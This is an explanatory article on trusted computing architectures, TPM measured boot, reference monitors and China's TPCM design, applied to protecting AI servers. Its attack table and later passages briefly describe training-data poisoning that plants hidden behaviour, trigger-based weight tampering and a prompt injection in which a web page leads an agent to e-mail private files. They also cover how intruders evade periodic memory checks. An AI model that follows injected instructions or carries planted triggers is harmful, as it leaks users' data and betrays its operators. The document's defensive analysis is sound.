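# Trusted computing architectures for protecting AI systems against attack

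## What is trusted computing, and what can be attacked in an AI system?

Trusted computing is a set of techniques for verifying that a computer has the hardware settings and software it should have. A protected component, often a small chip, records what the machine loads, and the machine's owner or a remote party can compare that record with a list of approved software. Engineers developed these techniques for ordinary PCs and servers, and advocates now also promote them for the machines that train and run AI models.

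The most ambitious version of trusted computing comes from the security researcher Shen Changxiang and colleagues in China. They want every computer to contain a second system that protects the main one. This second system is built on the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), a component that starts before the main processor and controls it. Chip makers elsewhere have built trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Both approaches use the same few ideas, most of which are decades old.

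The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification, uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour. People expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief to behave like a thief. In this narrow sense, a computer that runs exactly the software its owner approved is trusted even if that software has many security flaws.

### Measurement and the chain of trust

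The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. Measuring a piece of code or data means computing its hash, which can then be compared with an approved hash, called the reference value.

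A measurement can be trusted only if the program that makes it can be trusted, so a health check run by an operating system is unreliable once malware controls that system. Trusted computing addresses this by starting measurements at power-on. In measured boot, as Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it, each piece of code measures the next piece and records the result before running it, because code that ran before being measured could supply a false measurement of itself. The resulting sequence is called a chain of trust.

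The root of trust is the first link in the chain, so nothing measures it, and the Trusted Computing Group says that its misbehaviour cannot be detected. A faulty root could record the approved hash while starting different code, and every later check would pass. Confidence in the root therefore comes from outside the machine, through the manufacturer's reputation, certificates and expert review of the design.

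The measurements go to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the international standard security chip. It has its own memory, which the rest of the computer (the host) can reach only through a fixed set of commands. Some TPMs are separate chips on the mainboard and others sit inside the main processor. The standard is still in motion: the current version on the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates from March 2026. A TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), and host software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

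new PCR value = H(old PCR value ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ joins two strings end to end. One short register can therefore summarise any number of measurements, and its final value depends on all of them and their order.

Suppose a laptop's owner encrypts the disk and seals the disk key to the TPM, so that the TPM releases the key only when a register holds the value p that it held at sealing. A thief then replaces the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) with one that copies passwords. At the next start, the firmware hashes the changed file, and the register ends at a different value, q. The firmware still starts the file, but the TPM withholds the key because q differs from p, so the thief's program cannot read the disk. The program also cannot restore the register to p, because it would need a string x for which H(q ‖ x) = p,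 and finding one would mean running the hash function backwards. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, reports that Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption uses the TPM in this way by default, with measurements of the firmware, the boot loader and several other start-up items.

The changed file still ran because a TPM does not stop anything from running. The NSA calls it "an observer by design", and another component has to query it and act on the answer. Secure Boot, a separate mechanism, blocks unapproved programs at start-up but gives an outside party no signed evidence of what happened. The NSA recommends using both.

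Sealing can also cause problems during routine updates, because a hash comparison cannot distinguish an update from an attack. The security software company wolfSSL warns in *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* that a secret sealed before a system update may fail to unseal afterwards, since the measured files have legitimately changed. Someone has to keep the reference values current, but the data needed to do this is missing for most software. According to the NSA, few vendors published the hashes of their own products as of November 2024.

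Reference values matter even more when the party doing the checking is remote. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of what it has measured. The TPM signs the contents of chosen registers with a key that never leaves it in readable form, and the remote party compares them with values it considers good. Malware on the host could try to write a false report and have the TPM sign it. To prevent this, every report that a TPM generates about itself opens with a fixed 32-bit number, and the TPM will not use its attestation key to sign any outside message that opens with the same number. A chain of certificates links the key to a genuine TPM, and the TPM to a particular machine.

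All of this helps someone judge the state of the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that together maintain a system's security policy. If any part of the TCB fails, the policy may fail with it. The TPM is not itself the TCB, but it lets an independent party check whether the TCB is still intact, mainly at start-up. *SoK*, a survey of TEE designs (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), describes a measurement as a fingerprint of a program's initial state. The start-up record therefore does not change if an attacker later takes over a correctly measured program through a bug.

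### Anderson's reference monitor

Controlling what programs do after they start is an older problem than measuring them. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel of specialists to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), addressed the threat from a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. Until then, defenders had mostly put a barrier around the machine and its users. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained that such a user could exploit a flaw in the operating system to add code to the system or temporarily replace parts of it, and so gain unauthorized access.

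The remedy starts by distinguishing subjects, objects and operations. A subject is whatever acts, such as a user or a running program. An object is whatever the subject acts on, and the operation is the action itself. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* gives reading and writing as typical operations, and files and network sockets as typical objects. An administrator can lay the permissions out as a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the allowed operations in the cells. The row for a payroll program might have "read" under the staff list, "read, write" under the salary file and an empty cell under everyone's e-mail.

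A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks each access against such a matrix. Anderson put three conditions on it:

1. It must run on every access. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
2. It must be tamperproof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions.

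These conditions are hard to satisfy, as the panel found when it applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. If the operating system is treated as the monitor instead, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson thought that every other commercial system of the day was open to similar criticism.

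He also argued that "tiger teams" of hired attackers could reveal flaws, but that if a team failed to break in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. No known tiger team had failed. The same limit applies today when sellers of security products report that a product withstood a set of test attacks.

Anderson himself acknowledged that the concept is limited because it assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the machine, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works properly. The monitor is also limited by definition, because it only enforces what the matrix permits. If the payroll program may write to the salary file, the monitor will let it write a wrong salary.

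### The parts of an AI system

An attacker can target several very different parts of an AI system. Developers train a model on data to produce its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored on disk as a large file. To answer requests (inference), the operator's inference code loads them into the memory of an accelerator, usually a graphics processor. Below this code are the firmware and the management processors, small computers inside a server that let administrators control it remotely. The model receives inputs from users, documents and web pages. If it works as an agent, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions, it can also call tools such as a command line or an e-mail account.

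The table lists one attack on each part. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read what they should not. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered data or behaviour, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

| Part | An attack on it | What it breaks | Does it change any code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker plants examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Integrity | No |
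| Weights in storage | An intruder edits the weights file so that the model misbehaves on a chosen trigger | Integrity | No, but the file's hash changes |
| Weights in accelerator memory | A dishonest administrator copies the weights while the model runs | Confidentiality | No |
| Inference code | An intruder swaps in a version that skips the filter on the model's answers | Integrity | Yes |
| Firmware and management processors | An intruder overwrites the firmware so that the server no longer starts | Availability and integrity | Yes |
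| Model inputs | Someone alters an image slightly and the model misreads it | Integrity | No |
| Tools an agent can call | A web page carries hidden instructions, and the agent e-mails private files to a stranger | Confidentiality | No |

Most of these parts can also be attacked in other ways. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy techniques for AI, lists poisoning of training data and weights. It also lists model stealing, an attack on confidentiality through the input, in which an attacker sends a model queries and works out its parameters from the replies. In September 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported a warning from Wang Lihong, an official at China's cyberspace regulator, that even minor changes to an input can produce errors and that attackers could use agents with system-level access to break into networks. She also mentioned risky plug-in "skills" for agents.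 A malicious skill would put new code on the machine, so the "No" in the last row holds for the attack described there but not for every attack on an agent's tools.

The last column of this table gives a first indication of which rows a trusted architecture can cover, because measurement detects changed code most easily. Inference code and firmware stay the same from one start to the next, so a defender can keep reference values for them and notice a substitution, provided that the chain of trust includes them and someone acts on the mismatch. Management processors and accelerators run their own firmware, and a chain that measures only the main processor's software would miss changes to it.

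The weights file is nearly as easy to check. The Trusted Computing Group allows measurement of data as well as code, so an operator can hash the finished file and compare the hash each time the file is loaded. This does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and no reference value exists yet. For training data, a hash can show that the data have not changed since somebody approved them, but it will still match if they already contained poisoned examples when they were approved.

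Copying weights out of memory doesn't alter them, so comparing hashes can't detect it. Preventing it requires isolation or encryption, and how much is enough depends on the attacker. Schneider and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attacker, including one who controls the operating system, one who controls the start-up software, one who controls a peripheral device and one who inserts hardware into the connections between chips. Many TEE designs address only some of these. None of the designs they surveyed defended against an attacker who opens the chip or disturbs its voltage and clock signals to force errors.

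Measurement helps little with the last two rows. Every prompt is new, so there is no approved value to compare it with, and the altered image passes through unmodified inference code. A reference monitor would allow the agent's e-mail because the user gave the agent permission to send mail. The monitor's matrix records which operations the subject (the agent) may perform on the object (the mail account), but not whose instructions the agent is following. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

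## How does a computer with a separate protection system work?

A TPM relies on other components to act on what it records. Shen Changxiang and his colleagues consider this a flaw in the design of the whole computer, which a better TPM would not fix. They therefore propose a second system that can stop the first.

### The case against the TPM

In *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) divide the history of trusted computing into three generations. Trusted Computing 1.0 used troubleshooting and redundant backups to improve reliability. Trusted Computing 2.0 began with the TPM, which gave a single machine a hardware root of trust, protected storage and reports on its own state. Trusted Computing 3.0 is their own architecture, in which protection runs in parallel with computing. The generation numbers are unrelated to the TPM's version numbers, so a new TPM 2.0 still belongs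 to the second generation.

They mainly criticize that generation because the TPM is a passive device, which works only on what the host sends it. *Trusted Computing*, a set of lecture slides from the German university TU Dresden, also describes the TPM as passive.

Another complaint, made in *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*, is that an attacker could tamper with the code that took the first measurement. In the PCs that the early TPCM designers had in mind, this code was part of the BIOS, the firmware that the main processor runs first, which is stored in a flash memory chip on the mainboard. Suppose the approved BIOS has the hash A. An attacker installs a modified BIOS with the hash B and changes the measuring code so that it sends A to the TPM anyway. The TPM extends its register with A, and every later check passes.

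The designers therefore moved the measuring code into the security module and made that module start before the processor. An early patent filing, *Credible platform module and active measurement method thereof*, describes the same change and calls the resulting module the Trusted Platform Control Module, to emphasise its control over the platform.

Once an attacker controls the running host, the TPM has no means of its own to inspect the host's memory and detect the attack. The patent filing *Trusted computing platform of a computing and protection parallel double-system structure* overstates this weakness by claiming that a TPM's security depends completely on the security of the host. That can't be right, because the TPM in the stolen laptop withheld the disk key.

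Shen and colleagues call their alternative "active immunity". They compare it to the human immune system, which tells "self" from "non-self" in real time, and say that the whole process runs without human intervention. In a computer, though, "self" means whatever matches a set of reference values and rules. The comparison can run automatically, but people still have to approve those values and rules.

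### The parts and their powers

The Chinese national standard for the TPCM, GB/T 40650-2021, defines a "trusted computing node" as a machine in which a protection component and a computing component run in parallel. This recommended standard took effect in May 2022 and belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2021) series.

The two components have unequal access to each other by design. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025), which applies the national standard to servers, lets the protection component access all of the computing component's resources. The computing component cannot directly access anything on the protection side, and the two exchange messages only through a secure channel. A TPM is also isolated from the host, but it cannot access the host's resources.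 The alliance promotes Trusted Computing 3.0, and Huawei, which sells a product of this type, helped draft the specification.

The TPCM is the centre of the protection component. It is a small computer with its own processor, memory, firmware and operating system, according to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, part of a Linux distribution's documentation. It starts the measurements, compares the results with the reference values and carries out the response. GB/T 40650-2021 also defines a disabled state, in which the TPCM accepts only queries and the command to switch it back on. A server can therefore contain a TPCM that is not protecting it, so a buyer needs to know who can disable the TPCM.

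The TPCM uses the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) for cryptography. The TCM, the nearest Chinese equivalent of a TPM, stores keys and computes hashes and signatures with Chinese national algorithms. It adds little control by itself. Dong, Ding and colleagues (2020) treat the traditional TPM and TCM as having the same limitation in *基于 TEE 的主动可信 TPM/TCM 设计与实现*, a paper on building an active security module inside a processor.

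The trusted software base (TSB) is the software on the protection side that makes the judgements. It works with agents, which are small programs inside the host's software. In the openEuler design, an agent in the host's operating system collects a protected item's code and data and passes them to the TPCM. The TPCM forwards them to the TSB, which checks them against a library of policies. The protection system is therefore less separate than the diagrams of two parallel systems suggest, because part of it has to run inside the host.

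Shen and colleagues also call for a "dual-function" motherboard, which adds the trusted module to the board so that the chain of trust can begin as soon as the power comes on. On an ordinary board, a security chip cannot read the BIOS before the processor does or make the processor wait.

The last part, the security management centre, is usually on another machine. It sends policies and reference values to every computer in an organisation, assesses the state of each one and can decide whether a machine may join the network. Because the centre controls what every machine may run, an intruder who took it over could approve malicious software for all of them at once. Shen and colleagues divide the centre's work into system management, security management and auditing. For cloud computing, they add a trusted third party, possibly a government supervision department, to monitor the services,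 and each physical host supplies a virtual root of trust to its virtual machines.

In *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues, including Shen, apply the scheme to terminals. They trace the problem to the von Neumann architecture, the standard layout of a computer, which has no independent component for protection. In their design, the TPCM chip and the basic components it has to check receive power first. The chip measures the environment the processor will run in, and controls the processor's power and the initial configuration of the devices. Trust then spreads step by step as the machine starts.

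According to the paper's abstract, the method makes the device and its network applications trustworthy, but the abstract reports no prototype, attack test or overhead. The paper is also not an independent check on the standard, because the architecture and the standard come partly from the same people, though that doesn't make the design wrong. Huang Jianhui, the lead author, is listed first among the standard's main drafters, and one of his affiliations in the paper is Shanghai Suanshi Technology, a company that took part in the drafting.

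### Switching on an AI server

Take a server with a main processor, eight accelerators and a language model in storage. Its TPCM sits in the baseboard management controller (BMC), the server's main management processor. The BMC is usually the first part of a server to receive power, which suits the rule in GB/T 40650-2021 that the TPCM must be the first component to execute. Under the alliance's specification, the start-up then goes as follows:

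1. The TPCM starts on its own core inside the BMC chip. The national standard provides for a self-check at this point, but as the root of trust the TPCM has no other component to vouch for it.
2. The TPCM measures the BMC's boot program and operating system, and then the TSB.
3. The TPCM measures the BIOS while the main processor waits. If the hash matches the reference value, the processor may start.
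4. The BIOS runs, and an agent inside it helps the TPCM to measure the boot loader. On many Linux servers the boot loader consists of two programs, shim and GRUB. Shim helps to measure GRUB, and GRUB helps to measure the operating system's kernel.
5. The operating system starts, with an agent of its own. The TSB measures this agent, which then helps the TSB to measure and control the applications. The inference program is one of them.
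6. The inference program loads the weights. The specification doesn't mention model weights, but it provides for measuring key files while the system runs, so an operator could put the weights file on the list.

Until step 4, the TPCM examines everything itself. After that, agents in the host gather the data. In the specification's sample interface, the agent sends the TPCM only the item's type, hash and version number, and the TPCM replies with 0 for success or 1 for failure. The TPCM never receives the file, so it relies on the agent to have hashed the right one.

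Relying on the agents' reports is reasonable during start-up. The TPCM has already measured the BIOS, so it has reason to trust what the agent in the BIOS reports about shim. The same reasoning applies from shim to GRUB and from GRUB to the kernel. This is the same chain of trust as in ordinary measured boot, except that a component outside the host compares the hashes immediately and can act on the result.

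Hashing a large weights file can slow loading. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a server that hashes one gigabyte per second adds 140 seconds to each load, unless the program hashes the data as it reads them. Hashing during the read also ensures that the hash covers the data the program loads. If the agent hashes the file first, an intruder with access to the storage can swap the file before the program reads it. Neither method detects a later change to the copy in the accelerators' memory.

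What happens after a mismatch depends on how far the start-up has got. The TPCM has the most control if the BIOS is wrong, because the main processor hasn't yet executed any of it and the TPCM can leave the processor switched off. If GRUB is wrong, the processor is already running, so either the host software has to act on the "fail" reply or the BMC has to reset the machine. The specification does not prescribe which. Once the operating system is up, according to Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, the TPCM in the company's Kunpeng servers can stop a process, block a driver or other module from loading, disable a processor core or force the whole server to reboot.

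These powers make mistakes in the reference values more serious. With a TPM, an outdated value may lock an owner out of an encrypted disk. With TPCMs under a strict policy, if an administrator installed a legitimate BIOS update on a hundred AI servers and forgot to approve the new hash, all hundred would stay off. An operator can choose a milder policy that only raises an alarm, but then a malicious BIOS will also start.

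Accelerator firmware is the largest gap in this sequence. The alliance's specification describes measuring all the important firmware and software in the server, but its sample interface lists only shim, GRUB and operating system files, followed by "etc." Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* lists the BMC, the BIOS, the processor, the operating system and virtual machines, but not accelerators. Kunpeng's measurement of driver modules could cover the host's accelerator driver, but that driver is a separate program from the firmware inside the accelerator.

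Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* argues that lower layers of a computer can constrain the layers above them but not the reverse, and it counts device-specific firmware among the foundations of platform security. By that reasoning, checking accelerator firmware matters a great deal, because malicious firmware would work below the inference program, on the chip that holds the weights and processes the prompts. A vendor might be able to use the TPCM's access to the server's buses to measure this firmware too. Until a vendor documents this for a particular accelerator, a buyer should assume that the TPCM doesn't check its firmware.

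### Three places to put the TPCM

GB/T 40650-2021 allows the module to take more than one physical form, and openEuler mentions cards, chips and blocks of circuitry inside a larger chip. The module's location determines what it can monitor and do.

| Place | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip or card | The BIOS before start-up, and whatever else the board's wiring lets it reach | The processor's start, if it controls the power | The mainboard and power supply |
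| Management controller (Kunpeng) | The BMC's software and the BIOS directly, and later software mainly through agents | The processor's start, and later single processes, modules, cores or the whole server | The server board. It also shares a chip with the management software |
| Protected area inside the main processor | The host's memory, directly | Software on the ordinary cores, but not the first start of the chip it is part of | The processor chip, its power and usually the main memory |

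A patent filing for a separate chip, *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform*, gives an example of the wiring. At power-on, a switch connects the flash memory to the TPCM. The circuit supplies power to the main processor and moves the switch to its other position only later. A separate chip has the clearest boundary because no host software runs on it. But the board maker has to add the chip, the switch and the power control, and what the TPCM can observe after start-up depends on the connections the board maker provides.

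Huawei avoids most of that expense by using the BMC, a chip that servers already have. The company says its version needs no add-in card or other extra hardware, and no change to the server board. It also says this version closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds between the start of the BMC and the start of the main processor, but its description includes no published test of that claim. The openEuler documentation lists one supported server, the TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one type of BMC card, and leaves the run-time agent to an outside vendor.

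Huawei also describes the BMC version as physically isolated. This is accurate for the TPCM and the main processor, which are on different chips, but the TPCM and the BMC's everyday management software run on separate cores of the same chip. That software includes a whole operating system and serves administrators over a network, and the alliance's specification counts it as part of the protection component. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to verify completely. The TPCM core alone might meet that condition, but the whole BMC would be much harder to verify, and attackers have broken into management controllers before.

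A protected area inside the processor needs no extra chip either. Dong and colleagues built theirs on TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors that separates a secure world from the normal one. Software in the secure world can read the normal world's memory, but the normal world cannot read memory reserved for the secure world. In TrustZone's usual form, the secure software mostly runs when the host calls it, which is the same weakness Shen and colleagues find in the TPM. Dong and colleagues therefore gave the security module its own processor cores, so that it could run independently and monitor the host without waiting for the host to call it.

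This arrangement gives the module the best view of the host but the weakest separation from it. The module can read the host's memory without relying on an agent. But it cannot withhold power from the chip it runs on, and a flaw in that chip may expose both the module and the host. Designers continue to try other locations. *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the TPCM in a solid-state drive.

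For an AI server, the BMC seems the most practical of these places because it is already there and can cut the power. Its weakness is that it relies mostly on software running on the host to monitor the inference program and the weights.

### What computers with a TPM can already do

It makes more sense to compare the TPCM with a TPM and the other protections in a well-designed server than with a TPM alone, because a TPM was never meant to protect a computer by itself. Advocates of Trusted Computing 3.0 usually compare the TPCM with just the TPM.

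The complaint about the BIOS is out of date for such servers. Huawei's own *Trusted Boot* describes measured boot with a TPM on Kunpeng servers, where a hardware-protected root of trust in the processor verifies the digital signature of the BIOS and measures the BIOS at power-on. The attacker who installed a BIOS with the hash B would fail here, because the forged BIOS lacks a valid signature and no longer takes its own first measurement. The complaint still applies to machines whose first measuring code sits in flash memory that an attacker can rewrite.

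Unlike a TPM, Secure Boot can block programs, and it differs from a TPCM mainly in how it recognises an approved one. Secure Boot usually checks a signature, so it accepts any version the publisher has signed. An old boot loader with a known security hole will therefore still start unless someone has revoked it. A TPCM's list of exact hashes can exclude the old version by omitting its hash, but someone must add a new hash for every update, which signature checking doesn't require.

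Other chips also start before the main processor, as the TPCM does. Google's Titan chip checks a server's boot firmware before letting the rest of the machine come out of reset. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience uses a separate programmable chip for a similar check, and the chip keeps filtering traffic to the firmware's flash memory while the server runs. Byrne's *Axiado Rethinks Server Security, Control* describes a single chip that combines a BMC, a TPM and a hardware root of trust, much as Huawei combines the BMC and the TPCM. Axiado's chip also has circuits for running AI software that analyses the state of the server.

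Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* says that Trusted Computing 3.0 measures each layer, as measured boot does, but adds "proactive control" and control over which software may run. Huawei also says that a single Kunpeng hardware framework supports the TPM, TCM and TPCM standards, which suggests much of the difference lies in firmware and policies.

Other designs can also check a computer before it starts and keep a bad BIOS from running, so the claim that they cannot is wrong. The TPCM differs because it tries to give one module, outside the host, authority over everything the machine runs, from the first firmware to programs that run weeks later. On the AI server, the module that approved the BIOS at startup should also stop an unapproved program that an intruder launches a month later. By then, the module gets most of its information from an agent inside an operating system that the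 intruder may already control.

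## How are subjects, objects and operations checked while the system runs?

After start-up, the protection system can check the host in two ways. An agent in the operating system can pause a program's request until the trusted software base (TSB) decides whether to allow it. The protection system can also hash parts of the host's memory at intervals and compare the results with reference values. Checking requests can stop an attack before it does damage, but only while the agent works properly. The memory checks can reveal that an intruder has altered the agent, though the intruder may already have done damage by then.

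### Checking a request

To open a file, a program on an ordinary operating system has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to open it. This is a natural place for the agent to intervene. Linux, for example, lets security software attach its own checks to many system calls.

China has had a national standard for the TSB, *GB/T 37935-2019*, since 2019. According to 中华网's *从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news portal, the TSB captures the subject, object, operation and environment when it checks a request. Anderson's matrix already had the first three. The article doesn't define the environment, but it could include the account a program runs under, the time of day and the machine's latest measurements.

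*操作系统信任基的设计研究*, a paper on the parts of an operating system that support trust, divides similar work among a control mechanism, a measurement mechanism, a decision mechanism and a library of reference values. In a computer with a TSB, a check would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent intercepts the system call and pauses the program.
2. The agent identifies the subject, object, operation and environment.
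3. The protection system measures the subject and the object, or looks up a recent measurement.
4. The TSB compares the hashes with the reference values and looks for the combination of four elements in its policy.
5. The agent lets the call proceed or blocks it. Under a milder policy, it lets a suspicious call proceed and raises an alarm.

The strict version of this rule can be written as a formula, which is a reconstruction from these descriptions and not the wording of the standard:

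allow(s, o, a, e) if and only if H(s) = ref(s) and H(o) = ref(o) and (s, o, a, e) ∈ P

Here s is the subject, o the object, a the operation and e the environment. H is the hash function, ref gives the reference value, and P is the policy, a list of permitted combinations.

Suppose an AI server holds a model's weights in one large file. The policy has two entries for this file: the inference program may read it at any time, and a backup program may read it at night. The rule then gives these results:

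| Request | Subject's hash | Object's hash | In the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inference program reads the weights | Matches | Matches | Yes | Allow |
| The inference program overwrites the weights | Matches | Matches | No | Block |
| The backup program reads the weights at noon | Matches | Matches | No | Block |
| A modified inference program reads the weights | Differs | Matches | Yes | Block |
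| The inference program reads weights that an intruder has edited | Matches | Differs | Yes | Block |
| An attacker takes over the running inference program through a bug and reads the weights | Matches | Matches | Yes | Allow |

Measurement adds the refusals in the fourth and fifth rows. An ordinary permission system would usually identify the program and the file by their names or labels and allow both requests. The request in the last row is allowed because the attacker is using approved code. An agent that a web page has tricked into misusing a permitted tool would get through for much the same reason.

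A system can respond to a failed measurement by reducing a process's access instead of refusing it outright. *基于可信状态的多级安全模型及其应用研究* (Zhang, Xu and Shen, 2007) extends the Bell–LaPadula model, which stops secret information from flowing to people with a lower clearance. It adds a function that measures how trustworthy a process and the object it requests currently are, and the system then widens or narrows what the process may access. Zhang and colleagues say they proved that the system stays secure under the new rules, but a proof about the model can't show that a real kernel sends every request through the check.

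### What the formula leaves open

Whoever writes the policy has to decide what counts as the subject. Many inference programs are written in Python, so the processor runs a general-purpose program called an interpreter, which reads the inference code as a text file. If the TSB hashes only the interpreter, every Python script on the server will pass as the same approved subject, including any that an intruder has added. A useful policy has to cover the interpreter, the script, the script's settings and the libraries it loads.

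Many objects have no reference value either. A log file changes whenever a line is added, and each conversation between a user and a model is new. The TSB would block all of these if it applied the formula literally, so the policy has to drop the hash condition for data that are supposed to change. For those objects, the rule is Anderson's matrix with one more element.

A busy server can make many thousands of system calls a second, so hashing a 140-gigabyte weights file for each one is impractical. The protection system can store the result of the first measurement and reuse it, provided that it reliably detects any later change to the file. Once the inference program has opened the file, it can map the weights into its own memory and read them without a system call for each read, so the check covers the opening of the file but not every later use of its contents.

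The scheme also depends on the agent's position inside the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove the instruction that calls the agent, and the TSB then receives no request to block. 中华网 claims that attackers cannot get around the protection even with full administrator rights, because the hardware can cut the power or erase storage. But the hardware must first receive a signal that an attack is under way. If the agent no longer sends one, the protection system has to detect the change itself.

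### Measuring memory at intervals

Some parts of a running kernel should never change, such as its code and the system call table, which lists the address of the code for each system call. A rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) often replaces an address in this table. A request to list running programs then goes to the intruder's code, which leaves the intruder's programs out of the list. A monitor can detect the replacement by comparing the table's hash with a hash of the original, and it needs no information about the rootkit to do so.

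中华网 says that the TSB hashes kernel code, the system call table and process control blocks (the kernel's records of each running program), and that the next measurement cycle will certainly detect tampering. The article gives no measurement interval and reports no test. Whether the claim is true depends largely on how long the tampering lasts.

Suppose that a monitor takes an instantaneous reading every T seconds and that an intruder changes the kernel for d seconds, starting at a random moment, and then restores it. If d is shorter than T, the chance that a reading falls within the change is

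p = d / T

If the monitor checks every 10 seconds and a change lasts half a second, the chance of catching that change is 0.5 / 10, or 5%. Over 20 independent tries, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an intruder has about a 36% chance of making the change 20 times without detection. To catch 95% of single half-second changes, the monitor would have to check about every 0.53 seconds, or 19 times as often.

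An intruder who can work out the schedule can reduce the chance of detection to zero by starting a half-second change just after a reading, because the change will end more than nine seconds before the next one. Varying the intervals at random removes this advantage, but it only brings the chance back to about 5%.

The promotional claim is therefore true only of lasting changes to memory that has fixed contents and is on the monitor's list, not of kernel tampering in general. The process control blocks are odd to include, because the kernel updates them constantly as programs start, stop and wait. A monitor cannot compare a whole block with one stored hash. It would have to pick out the fields that should stay fixed, or check that the changing ones are consistent with one another.

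Even when the next check finds the change, the intruder has had up to ten seconds, which is plenty of time to copy an encryption key, often only 32 bytes long.

### Copilot and Vigilare

Researchers were building independent memory monitors long before anyone promoted them for AI servers. In 2004, *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues) described a small computer on a card that plugs into a PC. The card read the PC's memory directly over the PCI bus (the connection for add-in cards), without help from the kernel, and sent its reports to an administrator's laptop over a separate cable. The laptop could also poll the card, so a missing reply would be a warning. The paper compared the method to telling "self" from "non-self", as Shen and colleagues later did for active immunity.

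Copilot hashed the kernel's code, the code of loaded modules and the system call table, and compared the results with hashes made when the system was believed to be clean. Petroni and colleagues installed 12 publicly known rootkits on the test machine, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. This is good evidence that the method works against changes that stay in place. It is weaker evidence that the method works against unknown attacks, because nobody had written these rootkits to evade such a monitor.

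They also measured the overhead the checks added to a web server with 90 simulated users. The last column below applies the formula above to a half-second change and is not part of their experiment.

| Time between checks | Loss of web server throughput | Chance of catching a half-second change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% | 1.7% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% | 3.3% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% | 10% |
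| None (continuous) | 13.52% | Depends on how long one pass takes |

These overheads were measured on 2004 hardware and won't carry over to a current server, but the trade-off remains because each check uses memory bandwidth that the host could have used. Petroni and colleagues thought 30 seconds was a very cautious interval, because intruders typically broke in and came back days or weeks later. That was reasonable for rootkits, which are meant to stay, but checking every 30 seconds gives little protection against an intruder who needs the kernel for only half a second.

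Copilot had a more basic limit. The card could read memory, but it could not pause the processor or examine its registers (the small stores that hold the values the processor is working on). They wrote that Copilot could therefore never guarantee that the host had not executed invalid code. A TPCM can respond to an attack more strongly than Copilot could, but only after detecting it.

Vigilare, which Hyungon Moon and colleagues published in 2012, was an attempt to detect attacks that occur between checks. Moon's doctoral thesis at Seoul National University, *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (2017), includes this work and calls an attack that leaves no lasting trace a "transient attack". For example, a rootkit can hide its code in a kernel timer. The kernel runs the code at the scheduled time and discards it shortly afterwards, so a later reading of memory finds nothing.

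Vigilare watches the traffic on the system bus, the shared connection between the processor, the memory and other devices, instead of reading memory at intervals. A hardware unit called the Snooper copies the traffic and picks out the relevant part, and a separate small computer called the Verifier analyses it. If an intruder overwrites an entry in the system call table and restores it a millisecond later, a monitor that reads the table every ten seconds will almost certainly miss the change. The Snooper records the write, and any write to that table is suspicious.

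The Snooper has to filter bus traffic because of its volume. In the first prototype, the bus could carry a four-byte address and four bytes of data every clock cycle, more than an ordinary 32-bit processor could analyse as it arrived. A queue would not solve this, since a long burst could fill it and the monitor would lose data. Filtering is easy for regions that should never change, because the Snooper can ignore everything except writes to those addresses. It is harder for regions where some writes are legitimate.

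Moon compared Vigilare with a monitor that took snapshots of memory on the same type of system. Vigilare detected all the transient attacks on the fixed regions without slowing the host. The snapshot monitor missed some of them, and when it took snapshots every 50 milliseconds, it slowed a memory benchmark by 17.5% on average. A later prototype could also prevent a malicious write from permanently damaging the contents of memory. This added a small delay to memory access, but the design hid most of it.

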